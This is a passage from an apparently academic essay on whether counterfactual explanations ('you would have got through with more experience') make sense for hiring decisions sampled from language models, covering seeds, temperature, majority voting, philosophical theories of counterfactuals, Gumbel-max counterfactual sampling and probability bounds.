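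The variation behind these averages is very uneven. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that when Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, judged one set of answers five times, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of those verdicts had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For each of 29 tasks in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two models 50 times which of two good answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, but the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and on a few tasks the verdicts split almost evenly. These figures overstate the effect of chance, because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs. They still fit the pattern that Gao and Jiang found in hiring, where the variation was concentrated in a minority of borderline cases.

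### Seeds, temperature zero and voting

The simplest remedy is to log the seed. If the company knows the seed, it can regenerate the random numbers that led to the rejection. But the program compares those numbers with the model's probabilities, which can shift slightly with the size of the batch. Suppose the program picks "limited" if the random number is below 0.4400 and "relevant" if it is above. If the number is 0.43999, a tiny drop in the probability of "limited" is enough to select "relevant" instead. The seed reproduces the decision reliably only if the company also keeps the exact model and settings and uses batch-invariant software. Some providers do not offer a seed. Sunkavalli had no access to one and saved every request and response instead.

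Logging the seed makes the decision reproducible but no less dependent on chance. The applicant still had a 30% chance of getting through, and the log only records which random numbers she got. An auditor can still use the log to confirm that the company did not run the model repeatedly until it got the answer it wanted, and the log also makes it possible to compute what the same random numbers would have produced from a different file.

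The company could instead set the temperature to zero, so that there are no random numbers to log. But the two GPT-6 models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested accept only the default temperature while their reasoning mode is on. Where a temperature of zero is available, it reduces the variation a good deal but does not remove it. In Yagubyan's tests, the average share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

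Temperature zero has a less obvious drawback, which is that choosing the likeliest token at every step need not lead to the likeliest decision. Suppose the assessment of the applicant's file can begin with "Strong", "Limited" or "Some", with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. After "Strong", three quarters of the assessments end in "advance". After either of the other words, all of them end in "reject". The total probability of rejection is then 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.70, as in the example. At temperature zero the program always begins with "Strong", and the assessment may well end in "advance" every time. A single early word would then settle the decision, against 70% of the probability. (If the model wrote only "reject" or "advance", with no assessment before it, this could not happen.)

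A majority vote avoids this problem, because it depends on the whole output distribution. The company runs the model an odd number of times and follows the majority. With 11 independent runs, the applicant is rejected if at least six of them end in "reject". If R is the probability of rejection on one run, the probability of rejection by vote is

Σ from k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) · Rᵏ · (1 − R)¹¹⁻ᵏ

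where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 11. For the three versions of the file, this gives:

| Input | Rejection, one run | Rejection, 11 votes | Two single runs disagree | Two 11-run votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual file | 70% | 92% | 42% | 14% |
| Change A: two more years of experience | 20% | 1% | 32% | 2% |
| Change B: reworded summary | 60% | 75% | 48% | 37% |

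The vote makes the claim about experience much stronger, because the applicant would almost certainly have got through with two more years of experience and almost certainly would not have with her actual file. The claim about the summary is still weak, because the reworded file loses three votes out of four and a second vote would often reverse the first.

Voting costs so little that an employer could hardly argue that it cannot afford it. At the prices that Ul Haq and colleagues paid, 11 runs for each of 1,000 applicants would cost about $9 with GPT-6 Luna and $106 with GPT-6.1 Sol, or at most 11 cents per applicant.

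Voting is least reliable in borderline cases, where a single run is almost equally likely to go either way. Yagubyan found that 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time on average, but that for the harder half of the tasks even 50 votes were not enough to reach that level. If an applicant's chance of rejection on a single run is 52%, an 11-run vote raises it only to about 55%. More votes would eventually settle her case, but the result would depend on a two-point margin over 50%, which a slightly different summary could reverse.

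Voting also doesn't correct errors that the model makes consistently. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated grades made them more stable but no more accurate, since a model that grades too harshly does so on every run. A vote can also lower the applicant's chance of getting through, in this case from 30% to 8%.

### Repeatable decisions can still be arbitrary

A company that controls its software completely can make the system repeatable. It can fix the model version, use batch-invariant kernels, and either set the temperature to zero or use the same seed for every applicant. The system then gives exactly one result for each file, so premise 3 of the incoherence argument is false for that system. Every counterfactual has a definite answer, which the company can find by running the model once on the changed file.

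This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but a much weaker defence of the explanations such a system would produce, because the definite answer may depend on something unrelated to the applicant.

Suppose the company uses one fixed seed for everyone, and the applicant adds a comma to her file. The comma barely affects the model's probabilities, but it may change one word early in the assessment. The rest of the text is then much like a fresh draw, with about a three in ten chance of ending in "advance". If ten trivial edits each have this effect independently, the probability that at least one gets her through is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Some edits will leave the assessment unchanged, so the company may have to try more than ten, but it is likely to find one that works.

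The method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the smallest change that produces the desired result, so it would favour these edits. The company could then truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got through with a comma after "Manchester", and she could confirm this by having the company rerun the model. But the explanation would not help her understand what counted against her, and the advice would be useless if the company changed the seed. The explanation would serve only one of the purposes that Wachter and colleagues describe, giving her grounds to contest the decision.

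The company might restrict the search to changes in qualifications, but chance would still affect the answer. One extra month of experience might get the applicant accepted because it happened to change an early word in the output, while two extra years might fail because the fixed seed happened to produce a rejection for that version of the file. If both versions behave like fresh draws, with a chance of rejection of about 70% for the extra month and 20% for the two extra years, this combination occurs about 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). Both results would be true of the system, and together they would suggest that the company prefers less experience.

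Real systems can also be repeatable without making sound decisions. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Laya, an open model that returns probabilities directly, and it gave the same scores on all seven runs. Yet adding a single line to a CV, such as a name or a gender, made nearly all candidates drop by one or two places, including those in the reference groups. Depending on the line, between 11.8% and 23.5% of the shortlisted candidates fell out of the top five. Laya was also barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

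Priest defines a decision as arbitrary to the extent that it is unstable under changes that should not matter, such as running the model again, rewording the text or listing the options in a different order. Running the model again with everything unchanged tests whether a decision is repeatable, but a test for arbitrariness must also vary the things that ought to be irrelevant.

Priest ran such a test on 1,000 complaints about financial companies, each rewritten in 36 styles with instructions to preserve every fact. With GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about payment 3.8% of the time, and for 14.6% of the complaints the 36 versions did not all get the same decision. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 6.3% and 22.9%. Some rewrites did alter a fact, but in a smaller sample that two other models checked, leaving out the suspect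 rewrites only lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement from 5.0% to 4.7%. Even so, changes to relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as the largest average difference between writing styles.

A defender of repeatable systems can reply that every threshold creates borderline cases, and that nobody calls an exam arbitrary because a student who scores 59 fails when the pass mark is 60. The comparison works only if the nearest change that would have altered the result concerns something the decision is supposed to depend on. The student could have passed by answering a question better, but the applicant who needed a comma already had everything the employer was looking for.

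Voting removes some of this arbitrariness, because a comma that only reshuffles the random numbers has little effect on the majority of many runs, but it cannot remove the effect of wording that shifts the probabilities themselves. When Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and took the majority decision, disagreement about payments for GPT-4o-mini fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be due to chance. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. An applicant could therefore lose every repeat of the vote because of how the employer phrased the prompt.

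Repeatability can even leave her worse off if many employers use the same system. Priest notes, citing the philosophers Creel and Hellman, that arbitrariness is a particular moral concern when one system makes decisions at scale. Suppose ten employers advertise the same job and screen her file with the same model and prompt. If each samples independently, she has a 97% chance of passing at least one screening. If all ten use the same fixed seed, and that seed produces a rejection, they all reject her, and each can show that its decision is reproducible.

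## What "would have been different" means when chance is involved

Suppose the company samples its screening decisions from a language model and tells the applicant that she would have got through with two more years of experience. Philosophers have argued for decades about sentences of this kind, usually using coin tosses as examples. They disagree about whether such a sentence is true, but their main theories all give it a meaning.

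### Closest worlds

The standard approach goes back to Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968). On this approach, "if A, then B" is true if B is true in the possible world (a complete way things could have been) where A is true and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world. If B is false in that world, the conditional is false. For the woman who earns £30,000, the relevant world is one in which she earns £45,000 and the bank runs the same software. If the software approves her loan in that world, the bank's explanation is true. The method of Wachter and colleagues works in the opposite direction, starting with the desired result and finding the nearest input that produces it.

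Stalnaker's theory selects exactly one world for each supposition. David Lewis published a similar theory in 1973 that allows several worlds to tie as closest. In its simplest form, Lewis's version makes "if A, would B" true only if B is true in all of the closest worlds where A is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019).

In some of the worlds where the job applicant has two more years of experience, the model advances her, and in others it rejects her. On Lewis's theory, the worlds with a rejection are no closer to ours, even though the model did in fact reject her. An example by the philosopher Kit Fine shows why this kind of resemblance should not count. If President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world in which the button short-circuits and nothing happens looks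 far more like ours. Lewis accordingly gave little or no weight to resemblances of this sort. The two groups of worlds therefore tie, so on his theory it is false that the model would have advanced the applicant, and also false that it would have rejected her.

Stalnaker cannot accept both verdicts, because he holds the principle of conditional excluded middle, which says that either "if A, would B" or "if A, would not B" is true. *Illusions of Commutativity*, by Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, points out that the principle suggests there is a fact about how any unflipped coin would have landed. Lewis's counterexample, which he took from Quine, concerns two composers, the Frenchman Bizet and the Italian Verdi. It seems true neither that Bizet would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, nor that Verdi would have been French. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual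 Principles* gives Stalnaker's reply that "closest" is vague in such cases. On one way of making it precise, both composers are Italian in the closest world, and on another both are French. Each way makes one of the two claims true, but nothing determines which way is right.

Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. He observed that people normally deny a counterfactual by keeping the "if" clause and contradicting the rest. So if a recruiter tells an applicant it isn't true that she would have got through with more experience, the applicant will understand that the model would have rejected her anyway. Probability judgments also support him. Most people think it 50% likely that a fair coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. They cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100%, which is hard to explain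 if both are false. Similarly, one could say it is 80% likely that the applicant would have got through with change A.

Premise 2 of the incoherence argument, that such statements presuppose one result for each input, is therefore partly right. If the model has no single result for the changed file, there may be no fact about what it would have done. But the company's sentence is then false on Lewis's theory or indeterminate on Stalnaker's. A duty to provide a true sentence of this kind might be impossible to fulfil, but the company would still know exactly what the duty required.

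### Why high chances do not settle the matter

Lewis held that if a tossed coin might have landed tails, then it is not true that it would have landed heads. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek applies this even to very small chances. If a coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails, it might land tails, so it is false that it would land heads. Quantum mechanics seems to give almost every physical process some tiny chance of turning out differently than expected, so a person who jumps might not come down again. Hájek concludes that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, as are most of the counterfactuals people make. He thinks many of them are still reasonable to assert even though they are false.

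When chance leaves open what would have happened, Hájek judges claims about it more harshly than Stalnaker does. In a story of Stalnaker's, Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about how a coin would have landed if a thief had not run off with it before the toss. Stalnaker says that neither is right, whereas Hájek says that both are wrong. Hájek's reason is that if some further fact settled the outcome, the toss would not be a matter of chance.

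Even a very high chance of a different result is not enough to say that the result "would" have been different. Hájek's argument for this carries over to hiring. Suppose a chance of at least 99% were enough, and consider 500 rejected applicants who would each have had exactly a 99% chance of getting through if all of them had submitted better files. By this standard, each applicant would have got through, so all 500 would have. But if the runs are independent, the chance that all 500 get through is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The chance that the model rejects at least one of them is therefore above 99%, so by the same standard it would have rejected at least one, which contradicts the first conclusion. Any higher standard short of 100% leads to the same contradiction with enough applicants.

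One can avoid this problem by rejecting the step from "each would" to "all would". Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, counts a counterfactual as true, or approximately true, if the relevant chance is very high. The step fails on the versions of this view where "very high" can be less than 100%. Stefánsson (2017) instead keeps ordinary counterfactuals true by positing basic facts about what would have happened. These facts are unobservable, so a company could hardly cite one in a letter to an applicant.

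Change A does not meet Leitgeb's standard on a single run, because few people would call an 80% chance very high. It might meet the standard if the company decides by a vote of 11 runs, since two more years of experience would then have given the applicant about a 99% chance. Everyday usage is surely closer to Leitgeb than to Hájek here, and a company that said "you would have got through" when the chance was 99% would not be misleading anyone.

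### Causes that only raise the chance

The company might avoid "would have got through" and say that limited experience caused the rejection. In Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), a cause need not guarantee its effect. One event caused another if both happened and the second would have been very much less probable without the first. Suppose someone connects a bomb to a randomizer and the bomb goes off. That person caused the explosion, however low they set the probability, because an explosion would have been far less probable still without the connection.

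Lewis uses "much less" to mean less by a large factor, so a fall from 100% to 10% counts the same as a fall from 1% to 0.1%. Two more years of experience would have divided the applicant's chance of rejection by 3.5, from 70% to 20%. Rewording her summary would have divided it by less than 1.2. Lewis sets no minimum, but his illustrations use a factor of ten, so it is unclear whether her limited experience counts as a cause on a single run. With the 11-run vote, two more years of experience would have cut the chance of rejection from 92% to about 1%, a factor of nearly 80, so there is little doubt that her limited experience was a cause. The wording of her summary still fails Lewis's test, because rewording it only reduces the chance to 75%.

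Lewis discusses an objection many people will share. Suppose an event had an 88% chance with the supposed cause and would have had a 3% chance without it. The objector says that the supposed cause was probably responsible, but that there is a 3% probability that the event would have happened anyway, in which case the supposed cause did not cause it. The objector would likewise say there is a 20% probability that the job applicant's experience made no difference. Lewis replies that this assumes a hidden fact about how a chance process would have turned out in circumstances that never arose. The laws of nature and the past do not settle that outcome, or it would not be a matter of chance, and he sees no good reason to believe in an extra fact that does.

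Lewis makes an exception for what he calls "counterfeit chance", in which details of the past too small for anyone to discover in advance settle the outcome. Those details settle the outcome in the imagined situation too, so the objector is right about such cases. The pseudo-random numbers in a language model fit this description well. The seed settles all of them, and if the program gets the seed before it reads the file, the seed is part of the past when the file starts to affect the output. Lewis's argument against hidden facts therefore does not rule out a fact about what this particular draw would have produced from a better file.

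Lewis also denies that anything can explain why a genuine chance event happened *rather than not*. On his view, if the draw were genuine chance, nothing could explain why this run rejected the applicant when other runs would have advanced her. With counterfeit chance there is an explanation, but it refers to the seed, which has nothing to do with her suitability for the job.

### The bet on the coin

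People are tempted to hold the outcome of a random process fixed even when the chance is genuine. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell, 2021) describes the standard example, from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air, and it lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had bet, you would have won.

The example is a problem for several theories. In *Out of the Closet*, Ahmed explains that it appears to refute a simple one, on which your confidence in "if A, would B" should equal the earlier chance of B given A. That chance was 50%, but most people are sure that you would have won. The usual explanation is that betting would not have affected the coin, so when people imagine you betting, they leave the coin as it was. Noordhof would hold fixed whatever is probabilistically independent of the bet, while others would hold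 fixed only what is causally independent of it.

Michael Slote, who published the example in 1978, suggested that the correct reply to "you would have won" might be that the coin could have come up differently. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein (2021) also argues that there is compelling reason to doubt the common verdict that you would have won. On this view, the coin is still in the air when you decline the bet, and nothing fixes how it will land. If you had accepted, it would still have had an even chance of landing tails.

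The applicant's file has no effect on the random numbers, just as the bet has no effect on the coin. But the file does affect what the program does with those numbers. The intuition about the coin therefore supports holding the random numbers fixed, but not the model's words or its decision.

Even this depends on how you describe the process. *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which you guess heads and the coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But you could instead describe the events by your guess and whether the coin matches it. If you hold the mismatch fixed and change the guess to tails, the coin has to land heads. Nobody would choose the second description for a real coin. A program, however, can turn random numbers into words in several ways, and a formal model of the same draw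 has to specify which one the program used.

### Three readings

The company could mean three things by saying that the result would have been different. As before, let x be the actual file, x′ the changed file and R the probability of rejection. Let u be the random draw in the run that rejected the applicant, and f(x, u) the result produced by the file and the draw, so that f(x, u) = reject.

- **Certainty reading:** with the changed file, the model would not have rejected her on any run. R(x′) = 0.
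- **Same-draw reading:** with the changed file and the same random draw, the model would have advanced her. f(x′, u) = advance.
- **Probability reading:** with the changed file, rejection would have been less likely. R(x′) < R(x).

| Reading | Change A: two more years of experience | Change B: reworded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | False: R(x′) is 20% | False: R(x′) is 60% |
| Same-draw | Depends on the draw and how the program uses it | Depends on the draw and how the program uses it |
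| Probability | True: rejection falls from 70% to 20% | True: rejection falls from 70% to 60% |

The certainty reading is stricter than it looks. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential is never zero. A model that samples from its full output distribution could therefore write "reject" after any file at all, and no improvement, however large, would make a counterfactual explanation true. (Some programs discard the least likely tokens before they sample, and R(x′) can then be exactly zero.)

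The probability reading has the opposite weakness. Both changes satisfy it, but so would a change that lowered the chance of rejection from 70% to 69.9%. With the reworded summary, the model would still have been more likely to reject the applicant than to advance her, which most people would not expect on hearing that a better summary would have made a difference.

Adding "probably" is a natural but incomplete remedy. In Phillips's (2007) *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, a man misses a plane that crashes because of chance events, and it seems right for him to say that if he had caught it, he would probably be dead. Similarly, the applicant would probably have got through with change A, but not with change B. But this claim concerns only the changed file. Someone who was rejected despite having only a 10% chance of rejection would probably have got through with a different typeface,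 or on a second run of the same file. To learn whether a change would have mattered, an applicant needs the probabilities for both the original file and the changed one.

The same-draw reading requires knowing the draw itself as well as the percentages. Suppose, to simplify, that the program draws a single number between 0 and 1 and rejects a file if the number is below R. The applicant's number must have been below 0.70. If it was 0.65, either change would have prevented the rejection. If it was 0.50, only the extra experience would have, and if it was 0.10, neither would. A real language model draws a number for each token, so the company would need the whole sequence of numbers and the rule that turned it into text.

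In a system that always gives the same result for the same file, R is always 0 or 1 and the three readings agree, so Wachter and colleagues did not need to choose between them. When results vary, the certainty reading implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. If the number drawn for the applicant was 0.10, two more years would have made rejection less likely, but she would still have been rejected on the same draw. The comma after "Manchester" has the reverse effect. It gets her through with the same seed but leaves her chance of rejection at about 70%.

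### Whether a new run refutes the explanation

Suppose the company says she would have got through with more experience. Her lawyer has the model run again on her original file, and this time it advances her. The lawyer argues that the explanation must be false, because she would have got through with no change.

A second run on the same input is a new event with a new random draw, so a different result doesn't show that the original output would have been different. Stalnaker's theory evaluates a counterfactual at the world most similar to ours in which its supposition is true. If the supposition is true in the actual world, that world is the actual one, since no other world resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. Lewis accepted this principle too. The company did submit this file and the model did reject it, so it is true that if the company had submitted this file, the model would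 have rejected it, whatever a later run produces.

The principle lets us infer, from the fact that someone flipped a coin and it landed heads, that if someone had flipped it, it would have landed heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this inference is strange. Lewis and Stalnaker thought that such remarks are true but peculiar to say. In favour of the principle, suppose a friend tells you that you would win if you bet on heads, and you bet and win. The friend can fairly say "See, I was right!", which makes sense only if the outcome made the prediction true.

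Some philosophers, including Jonathan Bennett, prefer a weaker principle on which other worlds can be as close to the actual world as it is to itself. A world with the same file and a different draw might then be as close as the actual one, and the reply to the lawyer would fail. The reply would also fail if "would" requires a chance of 100%, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hájek, because the model had only a 70% chance of rejecting the file.

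The optimisation method can produce the absurd explanation that the applicant would have got through if she had submitted the same application. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories, the reply also rules this out, because she did submit that application and the model rejected her. The error comes from treating a new run as if it were the original one.

The principle does not apply to a different file, because the supposition that the file was different is false in the actual world. If the model advances her in a single run on an improved file and the company relies on that result, the company makes the same mistake as the lawyer. It could test the probability reading by running the model many times on both files to estimate R(x) and R(x′). To test the same-draw reading, it would need the random numbers from the original run, which new runs cannot recover.

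The lawyer's evidence may still be a good reason to contest the decision. The applicant also needs new runs if she is deciding whether to reapply. Her next application will get a new random draw, so her chances depend on R(x′), not on what the result would have been with a better file and the old draw.

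## Holding the random draw fixed

To test the same-draw reading, the company has to find out which random numbers led to the applicant's rejection, or at least which could have, and then work out what the program would have done with the same numbers and a different file.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard way of answering such questions. It requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from unobserved background variables. All the chance comes from the background variables, so once their values are set, the equations determine every other variable.

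Chatzi and colleagues describe a language model in this form. At each step i of the output:

Dᵢ = f_D(Sᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

Sᵢ₋₁ is the text so far, including the prompt. The network is the function f_D, which computes a set of probabilities, Dᵢ, from that text. The sampler is the function f_T, which turns those probabilities and the random numbers used at this step, Uᵢ, into a token, Tᵢ.

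Given such a model, Pearl's method has three steps, which Pona, Kazemi and colleagues set out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025):

1. Infer the background variables from what actually happened.
2. Change the input and leave the background variables alone.
3. Recompute the result from the equations.

The simplified program draws one number and rejects a file if the number is below R. The applicant's number was somewhere below 0.70, and every number in that range is equally likely. With two more years of experience (change A), she would have got through if her number was between 0.20 and 0.70, which is 0.50/0.70, or 71%, of the possible range. With the reworded summary (change B), she would have got through in 0.10/0.70, or 14%, of the range. If the company logged the number, step 1 requires no inference, and the answer is a plain yes or no.

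### Adding noise to every token's score

A program can choose among a real model's tens of thousands of tokens with a single random number. It lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which the number falls. This works well for ordinary sampling but can produce strange counterfactuals. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the tokens are laid out in the order "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15), "that" (0.08), and the number 0.80 falls on "your". Suppose a change to the prompt raises "all" to 0.50 and lowers "that" to 0.02. The same number now falls on "the", so the output changes from "your" to "the" even though the probability of each of those two words stayed the same.

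In 2019 Michael Oberst and David Sontag, who were studying sequences of decisions and not language models, proposed a sampler that avoids this. Chatzi and colleagues applied it to text. The program draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the natural logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

Tᵢ = the token t with the largest value of log Dᵢ,ₜ + Uᵢ,ₜ

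The added noise follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value no greater than x is exp(−exp(−x)). This noise makes the sampler choose each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, so nobody could distinguish this sampler from another that uses the same probabilities by looking at how often each output appears.

Suppose the screening model writes only one word, and the noise in the applicant's run was 0.5 for "reject" and 0.7 for "advance".

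| Input | Total for "reject" | Total for "advance" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual file | log 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.14 | log 0.3 + 0.7 = −0.50 | Reject |
| Change A: two more years of experience | log 0.2 + 0.5 = −1.11 | log 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.48 | Advance |
| Change B: reworded summary | log 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.01 | log 0.4 + 0.7 = −0.22 | Reject |

On this draw, more experience would have got her through and a better summary would not.

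The Gumbel-max sampler has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the program actually chose token t. With the changed input, it can choose some other token t′ only if the probability of t′ has risen by a larger factor than that of t, or fallen by a smaller one. In symbols, if P is the probability before the change and P′ the probability after it, the program cannot switch from t to t′ when

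P′(t)/P(t) ≥ P′(t′)/P(t′)

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of two tokens, "A" with a probability of 0.6 and "B" with 0.4, from which the program picks "A". If a change to the input raises "A" to 0.7 and lowers "B" to 0.3, the program would still have picked "A", because the change only made "A" more likely. Stability also rules out the switch from "your" to "the", since both factors are 1.

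To reuse the noise, the company must have saved it or be able to regenerate it. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes far less memory than saving one noise value for every word in the vocabulary. Saving only the initial seed would not have worked, because they changed words partway through an output, and a program that restarts from the seed at the ninth word would use the first word's noise.

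If nobody recorded the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* gives a way to infer from the text what it might have been. Each chosen token must have had the highest total of score plus noise. The method draws a plausible value for that total, then draws a lower total for every other token. Subtracting each token's score from its total gives its noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method produces a range of possible counterfactuals instead of one.

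### What the experiments found

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, for a story about a captain. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its gold and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new random noise, the story differed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched the original for more than a sentence, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

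A larger test used two models' answers to 2,000 questions. Twice for each answer, one token was replaced at random and the text after it was regenerated. In both models, the new text was closer to the original when the noise was reused than when it was drawn afresh. The single-number sampler also kept the text closer than fresh noise did, but not as close as the Gumbel-max sampler did.

The change in the captain's fortune is relevant to hiring because the screening model writes an assessment before it reaches a verdict. Stability limits the choice of each token, given the probabilities at that step, but a trivial edit can still change an early word, which can then change the verdict. The method also matches noise to tokens by position, so if the edit adds a word near the beginning, every later choice uses noise that originally went with a different place in the sentence.

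Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama generate fictional census records, changed each person's sex, and regenerated the later details with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. This pattern was not visible in the original records because men and women had the same median income. With a second model, Ministral 8B, changing a person's race from Asian American to Black shifted jobs from science and engineering towards the humanities. Fresh runs on the changed records would have been enough to find the average effect, but a claim about what would have happened to one particular person requires the original noise.

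*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* tests changes to the model instead of the prompt. One experiment edited GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. The researchers took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, inferred the noise behind each one, and computed what the edited model would have written with the same noise. It would have put the museum in Rome in 54.6% of cases and in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. On ordinary Wikipedia topics, where the edit should have made no difference, 10–15% of the text changed. A regulator could use the same technique to check whether a supposedly narrow correction to a screening model would have altered unrelated assessments.

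### Comparing actions by meaning

Token-by-token methods always make the token that the program actually chose more likely in the counterfactual. Pona and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when the same token means different things in different situations. In their example, a language model playing an adventure game with numbered options meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. A token-by-token method raises the probability of "2", which makes the model more likely to face the lion even though it was cautious with the bear.

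Their remedy is to add a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is courageous. The method infers the background noise behind the meaning, works out what the meaning would have been in the new situation, and favours actions that fit it. The hiding player becomes more likely to avoid the lion, however the options are numbered. The method needs only samples from the model, so an outsider can use it without access to the model's internal probabilities.

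Pona and colleagues compared the two approaches on 250 short biographies, after altering GPT2-XL to write about women instead of men. The subject's most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-by-token one. In a test on online comments, they replaced the last word of the prompt and checked whether the main emotion of the continuation changed. With GPT2-XL, it changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with the token-by-token one. With a small Llama model, it changed in 5% and 37%. The results were weaker when another language model devised the categories, at 27% and 54% for GPT2-XL and 41% and 67% for the Llama model.

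These figures measure how often the meaning stays the same, which is what the method is built to achieve. They don't measure whether the counterfactuals are correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this, since there is no independent record of what the model would have written.

For hiring, the company would have to decide which meaning to hold fixed. It might classify assessments as strict or lenient and ask whether an equally strict assessment would have advanced the applicant if she had more experience. This question is sensible, and perhaps closer to what she wants to know than a question about Gumbel noise. But the company imposed the category of strictness, and the program never drew a random value for it, so she would not learn what the program would have done with the random numbers it actually used.

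### Why output probabilities do not fix the answer

Suppose the company knows the exact rejection rates for both files but has no record of the draw and does not know how its sampler works. It can then calculate only a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the applicant would have got through on the same draw. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl studied such limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), and the ones needed here require only simple arithmetic.

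Let p be the rejection rate for the actual file and q the rate for the changed one. Every possible draw gives one result for each file, so there are four kinds of draw. Let a be the share of draws that reject both files. The other shares follow, because the rows and columns must add up to the known rates:

| | Changed file rejected | Changed file advanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual file rejected** | a | p − a |
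| **Actual file advanced** | q − a | 1 − p − q + a |

The applicant's draw is in the top row, so the probability that she would have got through with the changed file is (p − a)/p. The rates do not determine a, but no share can be negative. So a can be at most the smaller of p and q, and at least the larger of 0 and p + q − 1. Putting these two extremes into (p − a)/p gives

max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ probability of getting through ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

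With p = 0.7, the limits are 71% and 100% for change A (q = 0.2), and 14% and 57% for change B (q = 0.6).

Two simple programs reach these limits. Both draw one number between 0 and 1 and assign part of that range to "reject" and the rest to "advance". One program always assigns the lowest numbers to "reject". It rejects the actual file when the number is below 0.70 and the changed file when the number is below 0.20 or 0.60, which gives the lower limits of 71% and 14% calculated above.

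The other program puts "reject" first for the actual file but "advance" first for the changed one. It still rejects the actual file when the draw is below 0.70. With change A, it advances the file on any draw below 0.80, so every draw that led to the applicant's rejection would have advanced her. With change B, it advances the file on draws below 0.40, which are 57% of the draws that led to her rejection. A million runs of each program on each file would show the same rejection rates, and nobody could tell the programs apart from their outputs alone.

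A program could plausibly change the order. One that sorts tokens from most to least likely would do so for change A, because "reject" is the more likely word for the actual file and "advance" is more likely once she has more experience. For change B, "reject" remains the more likely word, so the same program would give 14%.

When the model chooses between only two words, counterfactual stability determines the probability exactly. Both changes make "advance" more likely, so a draw that advanced the actual file must also advance the changed one. The share q − a is then zero, which puts the probability at the lower limit. The Gumbel-max sampler therefore gives 71% and 14% if the model writes only its verdict. If the model writes a full assessment first, the probability can be anywhere between the limits, for the same reason that Maeve's story ended differently.

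Beckers goes further and gives an example in which the limits are 0% and 100%, so the output probabilities are uninformative. This requires p to be no greater than q, which Beckers more or less states, and p + q to be no greater than 1, which Beckers assumes in the example. If a change raised the rejection rate from 30% to 40%, the limits would be 0% and 100%, but if it raised the rate from 60% to 70%, the upper limit would be only 50%. Applicants want to hear about changes that make rejection less likely, and for those the lower limit is always above zero.

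The limits can be informative even without a log. At least 71% of the draws that rejected the applicant would have advanced her with two more years of experience, no matter how the sampler works. If the company decides by a majority vote of 11 runs, and one treats all the random numbers in the vote as a single draw, the limits narrow to 99% and 100% for change A and to 18% and 27% for change B. Voting pushes the rates for the actual file and for change A towards 0 or 1, and the closer they get, the less the workings of the sampler matter.

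### Beckers's objections

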